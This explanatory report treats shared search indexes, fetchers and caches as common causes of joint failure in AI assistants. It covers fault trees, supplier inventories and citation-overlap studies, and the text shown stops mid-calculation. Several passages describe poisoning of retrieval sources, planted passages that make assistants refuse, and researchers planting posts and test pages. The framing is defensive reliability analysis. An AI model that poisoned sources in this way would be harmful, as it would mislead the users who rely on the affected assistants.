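# Shared search services and source documents as common causes of failure in AI assistants

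## Why assistants that share a search service are not independent

Many AI assistants are retrieval-augmented, which means they fetch documents when someone asks a question and write the answer from them. The documents often come through a search service, a company or programming interface that returns web results to other software. The service picks its results from an index, a stored and searchable copy of web pages, which may belong to the service or to someone else. Two assistants from different companies, with different language models, can therefore draw on the same index, or on the same reference site, such as Wikipedia, that several indexes contain. A shared source is any site, document collection, index or search service that two or more systems depend on.

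A hospital might guard against an AI assistant's errors by putting each question to two assistants and acting only when they agree. A publisher might run every answer past an automated fact-checker. Both checks work only to the extent that the second system fails on different occasions from the first. A shared search service or source document makes that less likely, because one outage or false document can affect both systems at once. Reliability engineers have long known the same problem in pumps, valves and power supplies, and their methods apply fairly well to search.

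### From a question to an answer

Suppose a pharmacist asks an assistant for the maximum daily dose of a rarely prescribed medicine, and the assistant searches the open web. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the path from source to answer into six stages: the outside sources, their ingestion into an index, retrieval and reranking of candidate passages, assembly of those passages into the text the model receives, generation of the answer, and its delivery. In an open-web search, other organisations usually control the first two stages and much of the third.

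Evidence for the later stages comes from real use. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also sent the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each of the four companies through its API.

The model first either calls the search tool or answers from memory. Given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched 140 times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched 825 times. An assistant that doesn't search for the pharmacist's dose cannot retrieve a false page about it, so a shared search service matters only on questions where both assistants use it.

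When an assistant does search, it rewrites the question. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all of the resulting queries had fewer than 10 to 15. Most assistants send several queries per prompt, with averages ranging from 1.8 on Claude to 4.6 on Grok. They send some in parallel and others in sequence, and Amani and colleagues found that the later queries increasingly contain words from earlier results. The pharmacist's question might become the medicine's name plus "maximum adult dose", and the next query might add the name of a guideline from the first results. A false page that appears early can therefore influence later searches.

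The search service then matches each query against its index and returns a ranked list. The index is a stored copy, so it can keep supplying an error for a while after the original site has corrected it. The lists are short, averaging 5.5 results per query on DeepSeek and 14.1 on ChatGPT, and pages ranked below the cutoff never reach the model. The assistant fetches the pages or takes extracts from the service, and may rank the material again. It adds the chosen passages to the model's input with the question, and the model writes an answer with citations.

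Those citations show only part of what the model received. In the donated conversations, the assistants cited between 1.8% (Grok) and 34.1% (DeepSeek) of the addresses their searches returned. Across ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of the claims in the answers had support in a search result that the answer did not cite. An automated judge matched claims to results, and a match does not prove that the claim came from that page, since the model may have been able to make the claim without it. Still, two answers with no citations in common may rely on the same document.

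### The AND gate and the multiplication rule

A fault tree is a diagram that shows which combinations of smaller failures would produce an unwanted event. The event is at the top, and "gates" below it show how the failures combine. An OR gate requires only one of its inputs to occur, while an AND gate requires all of them. Redundancy appears as an AND gate, because the pharmacist gets two wrong doses from two assistants only if assistant A and assistant B are both wrong.

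The probability of the event above the gate is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

where the last term is the chance that B is wrong on a question that A has already got wrong. Independence means that A's error tells us nothing about B's, so that P(B given A) equals plain P(B). Only then may an analyst multiply the two separate error rates.

If assistants A and B are each wrong on 1 in 100 questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.01 × 0.01 of the questions, or 1 in 10,000. If all their errors come from the same false page, B is wrong whenever A is, so both are wrong on 1 in 100. Each assistant scores 99% in either case, so testing them separately cannot distinguish the two cases. Telling them apart requires asking both assistants the same questions and counting how often both are wrong.

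The false page also makes the error harder to catch by comparing assistants, because those that copy the page give the same wrong dose, which looks like confirmation. When assistants err for unrelated reasons, they will often give different wrong doses, and the pharmacist can see from the disagreement that something is wrong.

A better tree gives the shared page an event of its own. Let S be the event that both assistants retrieve the false page and repeat it, and let A and B now stand only for the errors that each makes by itself. The top event is then

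(S or A) and (S or B), which simplifies to S or (A and B).

S is no longer under the AND gate, so it can cause the joint failure by itself. Adding a third or a tenth assistant that reads the same page would not change this.

Careless labelling in a fault tree can easily hide this dependence. If an analyst enters "assistant A receives a false search result" in one branch and "assistant B receives a false search result" in another, the calculation will treat them as independent events. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives the general rule that a single failure entered under two names beneath an AND gate is wrongly counted as a double failure. A search index that serves both assistants therefore needs the same name wherever it appears in the tree.

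### Root cause and coupling factor

Engineers call an event like S a common-cause failure, in which two or more components fail on the same occasion because of one shared cause. Nuclear risk analysis describes such a failure by its root cause, which is the reason a component fails, and its coupling factor, which is the condition that exposes several components to that root cause. One example NASA lists is a set of check valves that technicians had installed backwards. Nobody noticed the error because nobody tested the valves after installation. The root cause there is the installation error, and a plausible coupling factor is that the same crew followed the same procedure on every valve.

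In the pharmacist's case, the root cause is a wrong figure on a web page, and the coupling factor is the search index through which both assistants find it. People who run an assistant cannot keep false pages off the web, but they may well be able to choose its search service. If only one of the two assistants could retrieve the page, only that assistant would repeat the wrong figure, and their answers would visibly disagree.

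Even a small shared cause of failure can remove much of the benefit of redundancy. NASA gives the example of a system that fails only if all three of its components fail, where each component fails once in 1,000 times. If the components are independent, they all fail together once in a billion times. If 1% of failures instead come from a cause that affects all three, the joint probability is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher. Even if only one failure in 1,000 has a shared cause, the joint probability is still 1,000 times the independent figure. These are illustrative numbers for hardware and should not be applied to search, but the general result carries over. With several redundant components, the probability that they all fail together depends mostly on the fraction of failures that have a shared cause, which engineers call the beta factor.

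NASA reserves the common-cause term for dependencies that the fault tree does not already show. The term therefore excludes the loss of a supporting function, such as power or cooling, when the analyst has drawn that loss as a separate event. A search service is a supporting function in this sense. If the analyst knows that both assistants use the same service, its outage belongs in the tree as a named event, and the common-cause term covers any sharing that nobody has yet traced. Counting the outage in both places would overstate the risk, but analysts seem more likely to leave it out of both when suppliers do not disclose which service they use.

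### False content and lost access

A shared source can fail by supplying something false or by supplying nothing. Xu and colleagues distinguish attacks on integrity, which make the system produce or act on content the attacker chose, from attacks on availability, which make it refuse or fail to answer legitimate questions. Accidents can also cause integrity failures, such as when an editor makes a mistake on a reference page, or availability failures, such as when a data centre crashes.

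An outage of a shared search service affects every assistant that depends on it, whatever their queries. A false page affects an assistant only if the assistant searches, sends a query that returns the page, and accepts its claim over any competing source. Two assistants using the same index may word their queries so differently that only one retrieves it. False content is therefore less likely than an outage to make assistants fail together, but it is harder to notice because the service returns results as usual, without an error message.

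Of the 64 attack studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 begin by corrupting material before retrieval, but only 4 of the 56 defence studies focus mainly on protecting the integrity of source material. These counts of papers are weak evidence of how often such attacks happen, but they suggest that defences are least developed at the stage where separate assistants are most likely to rely on the same material.

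A system's fallback is what it does when its search service fails, and one possible fallback is to answer from the model's memory. Amani and colleagues measured something close to this by rerunning the prompts on which each model had chosen to search, this time with web search switched off. An automated judge scored both sets of answers on a scale up to 5.

| Model | Prompts on which it searched | Factuality, search on | Factuality, search off | Completeness, search on | Completeness, search off |
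|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.52 | 2.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 3.47 | 3.30 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.13 | 3.57 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.50 | 2.91 |

Three of the four models became clearly less factual without search. Claude's factuality rose slightly, perhaps because it had been searching on many prompts it could have answered from memory. The scores are rough, since human raters came within one point of the judge only 67% to 77% of the time. The experiment also switched search off in advance, so it did not test a service that fails halfway through an answer. Even so, when two assistants lose the same search service and fall back on memory, their error rates can rise in the same hour although neither has read anything false. An analyst who multiplies their ordinary, search-on error rates in the fault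 tree will underestimate the chance that both are wrong during that hour.

A failure in one category can also look like a failure in another. An outage can lead to a false answer if the assistant answers from memory instead. Conversely, Xu and colleagues describe attacks in which a planted passage makes the assistant refuse to answer, so bad content looks like a loss of service. It therefore helps to record the cause and the symptom separately.

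### Cascades, and models that err alike

Joint failure, in which two or more systems are wrong or unavailable on the same question or at the same time, can have explanations other than a common cause. One is a cascade, in which one system's failure triggers the next. Assistant A might invent a dose, which a website publishes and assistant B then retrieves. Or a search service might go down and its customers all switch to a second service, overloading it. In a cascade, the later failure depends on the earlier one, so B would have been right if A had been. If the failures had a common cause, B would have failed even if A did not exist.

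Assistants can also share errors because their models are alike. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and attributes this to shared misconceptions.

Simple interventions can help distinguish these explanations. If both assistants give the right dose after the suspect page is removed from their search results, the page was the common cause. If correcting A's published answer is enough to correct B's, the error cascaded from A to B. If both still give the same wrong dose with search turned off, the error is probably in the models, and a different search service may not fix it.

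## Finding out which search services and sources an assistant uses

An analyst can include a shared index in a fault tree only after finding out that two systems use it, which is seldom clear from an assistant's brand name. To inventory these dependencies, the analyst has to trace a page from the site that published it to the model that processes it, and record who runs each step in between.

| Layer | What to ask the supplier | What to record |
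|---|---|---|
| Original site | Does the assistant favour, license or exclude particular sites? | The address of every page the search returned, whether or not the answer cites it |
| Crawler | Whose crawler collects the pages, and what name does it give to websites? | The crawler's name, and any important site that blocks it |
| Index | Who owns the stored copy? Is there a second index, and for which queries? | The owner of each index, and its share of the queries |
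| Search service or reseller | Which companies does a query pass through on its way to the index? | Each company, in order |
| Page fetcher and cache | Who downloads full pages, how long do copies last, and which customers share them? | The fetcher's name, the oldest copy it may use, and how to force a fresh download |
| Ranking model | Who orders the results, and who else uses the same ranking? | The supplier and version of each ranking step |

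Search services and sources can differ between versions of one product. ChatGPT may send queries to Bing, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, but ChatGPT for Healthcare does not use Bing for web search. In some restricted workspaces, ChatGPT uses stored web results instead of searching live.

The tool an assistant uses to fetch pages can also depend on the route through which its buyer reaches the model. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, sent questions through OpenRouter, a gateway that sells access to many companies' models. Claude Sonnet 5 downloaded pages with Anthropic's own fetcher, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek used OpenRouter's. Two assistants with unrelated models can therefore share a fetcher because their buyer reached both through the same gateway. Each combination of product, settings and route needs its own entry.

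The ranking row will probably be the hardest to fill. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says the order of results depends on "multiple factors" but doesn't list them. The first row is easier, because a buyer can often log the returned addresses. A separate log for each assistant is useful because Amani and colleagues found that each platform's search engine favors certain domains.

### Who supplies whom

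Public evidence on suppliers varies widely in quality, so every link in the inventory needs a grade and a date. A link is confirmed if either company states it in its own documents, reported if it comes from journalism or another outside account, and inferred if outsiders deduced it from tests.

The most useful documents are developers' help pages and their lists of subprocessors, the subcontractors that handle customers' personal data. A copy of Anthropic's list from July 2026, archived by ConductAtlas (2026), includes Brave Search as a web search supplier for all products and TurboPuffer, which sells a search database, for all products except Claude for Government. Anthropic may therefore keep some searchable material of its own, but the TurboPuffer entry is not enough to confirm this.

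Subprocessor lists can also omit search suppliers, so a supplier's absence from one is poor evidence that the assistant doesn't use it. OpenAI (2026) lists Microsoft only as a provider of cloud infrastructure and names no search supplier, although its help page confirms that it uses Bing. Data protection law may explain the gap. In the data-processing terms for its search interface, Brave (2025) maintains that queries do not relate to identifiable people and that it is therefore not a "processor" of personal data. By that reasoning, a customer could leave Brave off its list.

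Microsoft launched Web IQ, a search service for AI systems, in June 2026, and said at the time in *Grounding at scale* that the same infrastructure already powered both Copilot and ChatGPT. Brave (2026) claims to supply most of the ten leading language models and to be the only search index behind some of them. These claims are harder to use because Brave's announcement doesn't name the models and Brave is selling the service. The Information, a technology news site, named Meta, Perplexity, Mistral and Cohere as Brave customers in an undated article that appears to be from late 2024.

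Assistants also get Google's results from resellers such as SerpApi, which scrape Google's result pages (copy them automatically with software). The Information reported that SerpApi's customers included Cursor, Perplexity, Meta and OpenAI, though SerpApi's founder would not comment on OpenAI. SerpApi's website listed OpenAI as a customer as recently as May 2024, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Using SerpApi To Scrape Google Search Results* (2025). Google has since sued SerpApi, so these customer relationships need checking again.

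OpenAI also appears to have its own index. It confirms that it runs a crawler, OAI-SearchBot. A website must allow this crawler access to be eligible for ChatGPT's search results. The main evidence for the index is the labels that ChatGPT's servers attached to search results until July 2026. Resoneo (2026), a French search-marketing consultancy, collected 1,249 answers, of which 760 carried a label. The four labels were "labrador", "bright", "oxylabs" and "serp". Outside analysts take "labrador" to be OpenAI's index.

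To identify the outside suppliers, Resoneo sent the same queries to Google and Bing. About a third of the addresses ChatGPT had used appeared on Google's first page, compared with a twentieth on Bing's. When Google listed the address, nine in ten titles matched ChatGPT's copy character for character, including any ellipsis. Search engines add an ellipsis when they shorten a title, so the match suggests that the text came from Google's results rather than the page itself.

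In *What can we learn from ChatGPT Search Sources?*, Green ran a set of prompts ten times each. The main source was labelled "labrador" in 88.1% of 9,946 runs, and three other labels made up the remaining 11.9%. The prompts may not resemble ordinary use, and Green collected the data through Bright Data, which is probably one of the suppliers under study.

Bing is not among the four labels, even though OpenAI and Microsoft both confirm ChatGPT's link to it. Peec AI, a marketing-software company, saw references to Bing mainly in ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, which may explain its absence. The labels disappeared on 22 July, so nobody can repeat the measurement in the same way.

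| Assistant | Search service or index | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Bing | Confirmed | OpenAI; Microsoft, 2026 |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's own index | Inferred (crawler confirmed) | Resoneo, 2026; Green |
| ChatGPT | Google, through SerpApi | Reported | The Information, 2025 |
| ChatGPT | Google, through "bright" and "oxylabs" | Inferred | Resoneo, 2026 |
| Copilot | Bing | Confirmed | Microsoft, 2026 |
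| Claude | Brave | Confirmed | Anthropic's list, in ConductAtlas, 2026 |
| Gemini | Google | Confirmed for its page-reading tool | Google's documentation, in Chen and colleagues, 2026 |
| Perplexity, Meta | Google, through SerpApi | Reported | The Information, 2025 |
| Perplexity, Meta, Mistral, Cohere | Brave | Reported | The Information, about 2024 |

An assistant with its own search index can still share sources with assistants that use other indexes. In *ChatGPT built its own search index*, Rudzki describes OpenAI's index as a family of specialised indexes, including one for Wikipedia. A false statement on Wikipedia could enter OpenAI's index and Bing's separately.

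### Two names, one index

Suppose a company buys ChatGPT Enterprise, Copilot and Claude, and builds a fact-checker on the search tool from Jina, a smaller supplier. It can't tell from the names of these four systems which search services they use. Jina's tool used Brave's search interface when the software developer Simon Willison described it in June 2024 (Willison, 2024). Web IQ is also a new name for access to an old index, since Microsoft describes it as built on "the Bing global index".

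| System | Bing | Brave | Google | Own index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Confirmed | Unknown | Reported and inferred | Inferred |
| Copilot | Confirmed | Unknown | Unknown | Microsoft owns Bing |
| Claude | Unknown | Confirmed | Unknown | Possible |
| Fact-checker using Jina | Unknown | Reported, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown |

Any column with links from two or more systems is a possible common cause. ChatGPT and Copilot share Bing, while Claude and the fact-checker share Brave if Jina has kept the same supplier. Based on the known links, the company would do better to use this fact-checker on Copilot's answers than on Claude's. An "unknown" should not become a "no" when someone copies the table into a risk assessment. A "no" can be documented, as it is for Bing and ChatGPT for Healthcare, but the analyst still has to find out what that version uses instead.

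The table also doesn't show how heavily each system relies on each index. Most of ChatGPT's labelled results came from "labrador", so losing Bing would probably harm Copilot more than ChatGPT.

Some search services resell results from another company's index, which can make the supply chain longer than a buyer expects. Superset's *Subprocessors* (2026), the supplier list of a small software firm, lists Tavily for web search but not the index behind Tavily, so anyone who wants to know which index that is has to ask Tavily. The consumer search engines DuckDuckGo, Startpage and Yahoo also pass on other companies' results, according to eylenburg's *Overview of Search, AI/LLM and Maps Providers* (2026). A fact-checker that switched to one of them might still be searching an index the company already relied on.

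### Tests for undocumented links

If a supplier won't say which search index its assistant uses, a buyer can sometimes find out by experiment, most quickly by comparing search results. When Claude gained web search in March 2025, Willison (2025), in *Anthropic Trust Center*, asked it to search for facts about pelicans and entered Claude's query into Brave. The ten results were identical. Claude also output the definition of its search tool, which contained the label "BraveSearchParams". The matching results, the label and Anthropic's subprocessor list were three independent signs that Claude used Brave.

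Comparison works less well when an assistant mixes several indexes or reorders the results. A planted page gives clearer evidence. The tester invents a word, puts it on a new page that no other page links to, and submits the page to only one search engine. If the assistant can then explain the word, its search probably drew on that engine's index. Search Engine Roundtable (2025) reported that Abhishek Iyer submitted such a page only to Google and found that its content appeared in ChatGPT's answers almost immediately.

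The timing of a page's appearance in search results can also help show which service an assistant uses. Aleyda Solis, a search consultant, created a page that Google indexed and Bing did not. In *Confirmed*, her account of the test, she reports that ChatGPT still could not find the page when Google had indexed it but was not yet showing it in search results. A tester who stopped then would have wrongly concluded that ChatGPT was not using Google. Solis eventually concluded that ChatGPT was using the snippets on Google's result pages.

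The tester can also look for signs of the assistant's searches in the search engine's statistics. A Peec AI employee chose a website with no search traffic and asked only ChatGPT about it on certain days. Google's statistics for the site showed a spike on those days.

A company that wants to test several assistants could submit a different page to each candidate index, each with its own invented word, and make a control page that it submits to none. It should ask every question several times, because 11.6% of Green's prompts did not draw on the same source in every run. The invented words should be harmless codes, since a false claim might spread to other people's answers. A positive result shows that at least one query reached the index, but not whether it went there directly or through a reseller. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the page may have ranked too low or the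 assistant may have used another index that day.

### Fetchers, caches and stale copies

Server logs also provide evidence about the fetcher and cache. Chen and colleagues investigated these in the most detail. They ran two websites and, between 15 September and 10 November 2026, queried the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI about pages on them. They tested Google's API more narrowly because its page-reading tool was unreliable on their sites, and they queried ten consumer apps by hand. They always gave the assistant the page's address, so the results concern what happens after a search has found a page.

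Each page carried codes that a model could not guess or remember. The researchers asked for one code, waited, and then asked for another from the same page. If the assistant gave the second code correctly and the server log held no new request, it must have used a stored copy. They changed the page between questions to find out how long copies lasted. They also asked for the current value of public counters that only rise, such as the number of blocks in a blockchain, because an old value shows how old the copy is.

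| Behaviour | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used one customer's copy to answer another | In every completed trial | In every completed trial | In every completed trial | Downloaded the page again, even for the same customer |
| Time before a changed page reached answers | About 30 minutes | A day or more | A day or more | Not tested |
| Typical delay on public counters | About 1 hour | About 11 hours | About 8 hours | Near zero |

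The website with the wrong dose might correct its page at noon. If Anthropic or xAI had stored the page that morning while answering one hospital's question, a second hospital using the same interface could still receive the same wrong dose the next day. Websites can send an instruction limiting how long others may reuse a copy, but the three companies mostly ignored it.

The consumer apps varied more. ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat reused one person's copy for another person in all three trials, and Grok did so in two of three. Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI never did.

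The caches also store errors. After a missing page was restored, Chen and colleagues saw no new request for it from Anthropic for up to about 11 hours, and none from xAI at any delay they tested. OpenAI began requesting the page again after about 25 minutes, but in 70% of those trials it still reported the original error. An outage of a few minutes at a reference site can therefore make a page unavailable to an assistant's users for hours.

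A request in a server log doesn't prove that the new text of a changed page reached the user. In about 60% of follow-up questions, OpenAI downloaded the new version but still answered from the old one. Testers also can't rely on the name a fetcher gives. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers identified themselves, but xAI's identified itself as an ordinary browser and sent a median of six requests per question, from thousands of different IP addresses. The researchers could recognise it only because they had put a different tag in the URL for each company.

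Assistants that fetch the same page may also read different parts of it. OpenAI rejected four of eight file formats, including Markdown and Word documents, and xAI read only the first half megabyte of a long page. None of the three read text that a page adds by running a script. Differences in what they read could keep a false claim from reaching some assistants, but could also hide a correction from them.

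These results come from new websites with no reputation, which the companies may treat differently from established ones. The results can also become outdated quickly. Partway through the study, Anthropic began to obey one of the instructions it had been ignoring. Because each company received its own version of every address, the experiment could not have detected a cache that two companies share. For now, a buyer can log the age of Anthropic's copies, because its interface shows when it retrieved a page. The interface also lets developers request a fresh copy. Chen and colleagues found neither option at OpenAI or xAI.

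### Keeping the record

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act provides a model for the inventory. Since January 2025, it has required banks, insurers and most other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for digital services. Firms use standard forms to link each contract to the business function it supports and to identify each supplier by a code. For critical or important functions, they must also list the subcontractors the service relies on, show each subcontractor's place in the supply chain, and record how easily they could replace the supplier.

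A bank that used ChatGPT and Copilot for a critical function would list OpenAI and Microsoft as direct suppliers. If OpenAI disclosed its use of Bing, Microsoft would appear again under OpenAI, and the repeated code would show the connection whatever product name Microsoft used. The duty also covers subcontractors that handle no personal data, so it would still apply to a search supplier that received only anonymous queries.

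The register would still miss much of what a search inventory needs. Its codes identify companies rather than indexes, and since Microsoft also sells OpenAI cloud computing, a match might have nothing to do with search. The register covers only companies linked by contracts, so it would omit Wikipedia, and it would omit Google when a reseller scrapes Google's results without permission. The standard forms also have no fields for the age of cached pages or the share of queries that goes to each index. An organisation that adapts the forms should add those two fields, along with the index's name, the product settings, the grade of evidence and the date of the last check.

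The date matters because suppliers can change with little notice. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Quietly Adds Shopify As A Shopping Search Partner* reported that in 2025 OpenAI added Shopify to its documented search providers without a formal announcement. OpenAI promises business customers notice of new subprocessors and 30 days to object, but its subprocessor list includes no search suppliers. It could therefore probably replace one without giving that notice, and a customer might learn of the change only by repeating the tests.

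## Measuring how far assistants cite the same sources

A supplier inventory shows that two assistants could reach the same page, but not how often they do. To find out, an analyst can ask both assistants the same questions and measure their citation overlap, which is the share of cited sites or pages that they have in common. Researchers published many such comparisons in 2026, often for companies that want assistants to cite their websites. Most of the figures are low, but the same studies contain good reasons not to treat the assistants as independent.

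### Overlap and concentration

Researchers usually measure citation overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items on both lists by the number of different items on either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose assistants A and B each cite five websites for the pharmacist's dose, and two of the sites are the same. Together they cite eight different sites, so the overlap is 2/8, or 0.25. The overlap ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. It is lower than the share of each list that appears on the other, which here is 2/5, or 0.4.

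Lists of unequal length lower the value further. If A cites three pages and B cites those three plus 27 more, the overlap is 3/30, or 0.1. Containment, the share of A's pages that B also cites, is more useful to someone who wants B to catch A's errors, and in this example it is 100%.

Top-k concentration is the share of a single assistant's citations that go to its k most cited sites. If an assistant gives 100 citations, with 30 to one site, 15 to a second, 5 to a third and one each to 50 others, its top-1 concentration is 30% and its top-3 concentration is 50%. An error on the most cited site could affect many of the assistant's answers.

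The Jaccard index ignores how often an assistant cites each site, so it can be low even when two assistants rely heavily on the same site. Suppose a second assistant also gives 30 of its 100 citations to that leading site, and the other 70 to sites the first never cites. The two have one site in common out of 123, an overlap of 0.008, yet both depend on that site for 30% of their citations. A weighted overlap accounts for this by taking the smaller of the two assistants' citation shares for each site and adding the results, which gives 0.30 here.

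*Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports that, for Chinese questions, the two companies' AI search tools shared only 103 of 3,183 sites, an overlap of 0.032. One of the 103 was Baidu's own online encyclopedia, Baidu Baike.

### Ten platforms and 120 questions

The broadest comparison is *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, by Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University. In March 2026, they put 120 questions to ten AI search platforms, four used mainly in English and six in Chinese. The questions, about half in English and half in Chinese, covered product recommendations, technical documentation, news and opinion. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains.

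Concentration varied widely between assistants. DeepSeek gave 20.5% of its citations to its 20 most cited domains, while Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, gave 70.8%. Ownership partly explains this. Baidu's own sites received 24.4% of Wenxin's citations, nearly 14 times their share on the other platforms, and ByteDance's and Tencent's assistants also favoured their owners' sites. Concentration also varied by subject, with a median top-20 share of 46.8% for product questions and 30.7% for news.

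Liu and colleagues compared the platforms' lists of most cited domains. The average overlap score across all pairs was 0.201 for the top 20, or about seven shared domains. But Google AI and Grok scored 0.67 on their top 10, sharing eight domains, and Reddit was first on both lists. DeepSeek and Qwen shared six of their top 10. A buyer who relied on the average would therefore badly underestimate the overlap between Google AI and Grok.

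The number of platforms that cite a site gives a different picture from its total citations:

| Site | Citations | Platforms citing it, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 572 | 4 |
| YouTube | 497 | 3 |
| Baijiahao (Baidu's publishing platform) | 290 | 1 |
| Sina (Chinese news portal) | 270 | 9 |
| SMZDM (Chinese shopping advice) | 268 | 10 |
| NetEase (Chinese news portal) | 250 | 9 |

An error on SMZDM could reach all ten platforms, even though SMZDM has fewer citations than Baijiahao, where an error would mostly affect Wenxin. Ordinary users can publish on many of the cited sites, including six to ten of each platform's ten most cited domains. Liu and colleagues later planted posts on some of these sites.

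These figures pool all 120 questions, so Google AI and Grok may have cited Reddit on different questions, or cited different threads on the same one. The 0.67 is good evidence that they depend on the same sites, but it does not estimate how often the same page would reach both. Each platform answered each question only once, so the study cannot distinguish lasting differences between platforms from chance variation in a single run.

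### Overlap on the same question

Overlap is much lower when researchers compare answers question by question. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) compared the domains that four AI systems cited with those in Google's top ten results. It used 1,000 requests for rankings, such as the most reliable smartphones, made from 100 templates and ten consumer topics.

| System | Mean overlap with Google's top ten | Median |
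|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.1% | 8.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.6% | 8.7% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 15.2% | 14.3% |

Newer models have replaced these, and shopping questions may differ from a pharmacist's. Gemini was using Google Search, so its score still shows that two systems can share a search service and have an overlap of about 11%.

Measured overlap also depends on whether domains or exact pages are compared. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compared four engines on the same prompts on one day in June. The mean overlap was 0.0265 for domains and 0.0079 for exact pages, and 84.9% of the 73 comparisons had no page in common. Only ten prompts had results from all four engines, so these averages are rough.

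A larger audit is consistent with this. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) collected the citations that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave for 712 queries about politics, health and the environment. They did not calculate the overlap, but their totals limit what it could be. The engines' separate counts of distinct pages add up to 27,264, and the combined list has 26,266, so at most 998 pages, or about 4%, appeared in more than one engine's citations. By the same calculation, between 16% and 48% of domains did. Tracking tags in web addresses can make one page look like several, and the audit does not mention removing them, so the page figure may be too low.

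Analysts can count shared citations by page or by domain, depending on the kind of failure they are studying. A false dose on one page can mislead two assistants only if both read that page or a copy of it. A compromised account, a bad editorial policy or an outage at the website can affect many pages at once, so the domain is the better unit for studying those failures.

### How far an assistant agrees with itself

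Low citation overlap between two assistants is hard to interpret until the analyst knows how much one assistant's citations change when it answers the same question again. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, measured this variation in July 2026. They sent 200 prompts to the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, set the location to Germany or the United States, and repeated each combination 50 times, usually within minutes, for a total of 60,000 responses. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) reports lower values from another set of repeated queries, but the same order for the three engines.

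| Engine | Domain overlap between two runs, Busch-Geertsema and colleagues | Domain overlap between two runs, *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.38 | about 0.30 |
| ChatGPT | 0.54 | about 0.40 |
| Perplexity | 0.85 | about 0.50 |

Perplexity's 0.85 is not quite comparable with the other two values in its column, because Busch-Geertsema and colleagues counted every source that Perplexity displayed but only the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cited. Differences in how much the search queries varied probably explain some of the gap too. Perplexity used the same query in all 50 runs for 298 of the 400 combinations of prompt and country, whereas ChatGPT did so for 2.

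The baseline is even lower for exact pages. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, repeatedly sent 651 questions about home internet service to the small OpenAI model behind their ChatGPT data. Two runs on the same day overlapped by 15% in cited pages and 2.7% in search queries. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026), which ran each query 20 times, found that repeated searches often return different pages from the same websites.

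Busch-Geertsema and colleagues define an "engine penalty" that takes this baseline into account. It is the average similarity of each engine to itself, minus the similarity between the two engines:

penalty = ½ (J(A, A) + J(B, B)) − J(A, B)

They applied it to the lists of items in the answers, but it works equally well for sources. Suppose two runs of assistant A have a domain overlap of 0.54, two runs of B have 0.38, and A and B have 0.20 with each other. The baseline is the average of the first two figures, 0.46, and subtracting 0.20 gives a penalty of 0.26. The overlap between A and B is only a fifth of the maximum of 1, but over two-fifths of the baseline. A penalty of zero would mean that replacing A with B changes the sources no more than running the same assistant again.

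Engines differ in the sources they select by more than random variation explains. The domain overlap of 0.0265 in *Scoring With the Engine* is far below any of the self-overlaps, although the prompts were different. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and Gemini, and also found much larger differences between systems than between two runs of one system. An analyst still has to ask whether selecting different sources makes assistants fail on different occasions.

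### Why low overlap does not establish independence

Chen and Koudas found that two runs of the same assistant had only 15% of their cited pages in common, even though both runs used the same model, search service and index. A low overlap between two different assistants therefore does not show that they rely on separate suppliers.

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries and found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. Chen and Koudas found that 93% of the pages Gemini cited were absent from the public Google results they collected, even though Gemini was using Google Search.

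Chen and Koudas also found that 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were absent from Google's top 50 results, although 51% of the pages came from websites that did appear there. This is hard to reconcile with Resoneo's finding that about a third of ChatGPT's addresses were on Google's first page. Chen and Koudas used a small model through the API, while Resoneo studied ChatGPT itself, so the search suppliers may have been different. Whatever the explanation, page overlap with a public search engine is an unreliable test of who supplies an assistant's search results.

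#### Pages retrieved but not cited

For each question, Chen and Koudas saw ChatGPT retrieve 26 pages on average and cite 3. Suppose two assistants retrieve exactly the same 26 pages and each cites 3 of them at random. The chance that they have no citation in common is

C(23, 3) / C(26, 3) = 1,771 / 2,600 ≈ 0.68.

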